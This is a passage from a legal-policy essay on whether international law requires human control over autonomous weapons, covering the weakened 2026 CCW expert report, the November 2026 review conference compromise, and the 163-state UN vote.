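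A few lines in the earlier draft might have supported something more. Human Rights Watch reports that states cut the reference to ethical considerations, narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law, and removed references to design and development and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening provisions that had wide support. Austria also complained in the United Nations meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

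Removing the ethical reference has limited legal effect, because a sentence acknowledging ethical concerns would not have given commanders any rule to follow. But the strongest reasons for requiring a human decision in an otherwise lawful attack are ethical, and the report no longer mentions such concerns.

The narrower scope has more practical consequences. A text limited to humanitarian law has little to offer someone whom the police kill in a town at peace. During the debate, Bangladesh had asked for a reference to all applicable international law for roughly this reason, while Israel objected that it would import duties from other bodies of law. (In den Bosch described the result as covering "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase that could be slightly wider than Human Rights Watch's description.)

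Removing the references to predictability and reliability weakens human control. In August the ICRC had called those requirements essential to making human control meaningful, because people cannot limit the effects of a weapon whose behaviour they cannot foresee. Some of the idea survives, since In den Bosch said that the measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

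RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that the United States and Russia had removed a requirement for a person to check military targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement would have come much closer to putting a human in the loop. The agency said American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments. If this account is right, governments considered something like the officer's approval in version A but could not agree on it. Two of the largest military powers are very unlikely to consider such a rule already binding if they refused to include it in a non-binding text.

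The drafts also included the language of the Martens Clause, as in the version that the GGE on LAWS circulated in December 2025. Human Rights Watch does not list the clause among the deletions. Keeping or deleting it would make little difference, because it is already in the preamble of the CCW and repeating it would not settle which reading of "humanity" is correct.

Even the provisions that survived are weak evidence of customary law, because Turkey qualified its acceptance of them. A few hours before the report was adopted, Turkey's delegate told the United Nations meeting that his country accepted the word "must" only as a reference to duties each state already had. He said the references to control and human judgement created no new standard and did not require constant direct control. Turkey was willing to treat the text as "a technical reference", he said, but did not acknowledge that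 the provisions reflected customary law.

Turkey spoke only for itself, and other governments may take the text more seriously. But the group's mandate was to draft elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature, and the group repeated that reservation in its recommendations. Delegates could therefore agree to a sentence containing "must" without agreeing that the law already imposed the duty.

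The table compares the standards by applying each one to the drone. The results are inferences from each standard, on the assumption that the targets are people carrying rifles and the attack is otherwise lawful.

| Standard | Version A | Version B over the desert for 30 minutes | Version B over a province for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed | Allowed if the commander's judgement was "appropriate" | Unclear |
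| CCW report of September 2026 | Allowed | Probably allowed | Doubtful, because the commander cannot anticipate the effects |
| ICRC proposal | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Holy See's principle | Allowed if the officer really decides | Banned | Banned |

The two standards that governments have adopted allow version B at least sometimes, and the two that would always ban it are proposals.

### The Review Conference

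The CCW's member states hold a review conference every five years. Before the November 2026 conference, Human Rights Watch and two other organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, which is how the CCW adds binding rules on a type of weapon (Human Rights Watch, 12 November). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026.

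They had reason to expect more than in 2021, when a similar conference ended with a vague mandate for ten days of talks. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for that. By September 2026, the number of states that supported moving to negotiations had risen to 76, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70 of 128).

A majority is not enough, however, because the CCW works by consensus. Overnight talks ended on 21 November with a compromise. A News reports that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker.

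Russia resisted most openly. In September its delegate had told the United Nations meeting that existing law fully applied and that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Russia also believes that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It called human control important for complying with humanitarian law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. A duty that each government may define for itself does not restrain any of them. Russia could say, for example, that the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was under human control because people had programmed it to go there.

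Diplomats at the conference told the Guardian that the Russian delegation had deliberately drawn out the discussions and had not acted in good faith, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. These accounts come from people on the other side of the dispute, though Russia's stated position gave it a clear interest in delay.

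The United States also rejected binding rules but behaved differently. The diplomats said it looked for a statement everyone could accept. The American delegation told the conference that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons when they met at a summit of Pacific states. The delegation considered human control necessary as a matter of policy but refused to be bound by it.

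Several American allies agreed with the refusal. RBC-Ukraine reports that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom, France and Germany were among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, and that some delegates thought existing humanitarian law was sufficient. So the result was not due to two governments alone, even if Russia did most to obstruct the talks.

Support for a treaty was nevertheless broad. The campaigners' coalition counted more than 95 countries in favour during the conference, while LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying the Guardian, reported more than 100. The larger count may include governments that were only willing to accept a protocol. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, although it has confirmed testing drones that select their own targets. A government can consistently use a weapon while asking for a rule that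 would also bind its enemy, but it evidently does not think the rule exists yet.

### What 163 votes are evidence of

In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. After the Geneva conference, the Red Cross urged governments to act on that call, Anews reported.

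The vote shows that most governments consider the present situation unsatisfactory. Campaigners can reasonably say that the vote is better evidence of public conscience than an opinion poll, because governments have had more than a decade to hear the arguments and have something to lose. The vote also comes closer than a poll to the open debate that Sparrow has in mind.

But a call to negotiate a rule suggests that the rule does not exist yet. This inference is not certain, because states sometimes write a treaty to confirm what they already regard as law. In 1946, two years before governments adopted the Genocide Convention, the General Assembly expressly declared that genocide was already a crime under international law. The 163 states, by contrast, asked for an instrument and disagree about what it should contain. Some would ban all autonomous weapons aimed at people, while others might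 be content to regulate how armies use them.

Governments have not shown agreement through their practice either. Those most likely to use autonomous weapons object to new duties, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice was unwilling to find a customary ban on nuclear weapons while nuclear powers and their allies held to deterrence. A state that objects persistently while a customary rule is forming is also generally not bound by it. Russia, the United States and Turkey have been putting their objections on record to avoid being bound, or at least with that effect.

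States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told reporters that governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months, and A News mentions the General Assembly as a possible forum. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the main military powers would probably stay out.

If a treaty adopted the Red Cross's wording and the commander's government ratified it, launching version B against a man with a rifle would violate humanitarian law. His death would then be arbitrary under the Covenant because the attack was unlawful. Governments could therefore bring about the conclusion that Heyns reported by agreeing to such a treaty, whether or not killing by machine is arbitrary by nature, but they have not yet done so.
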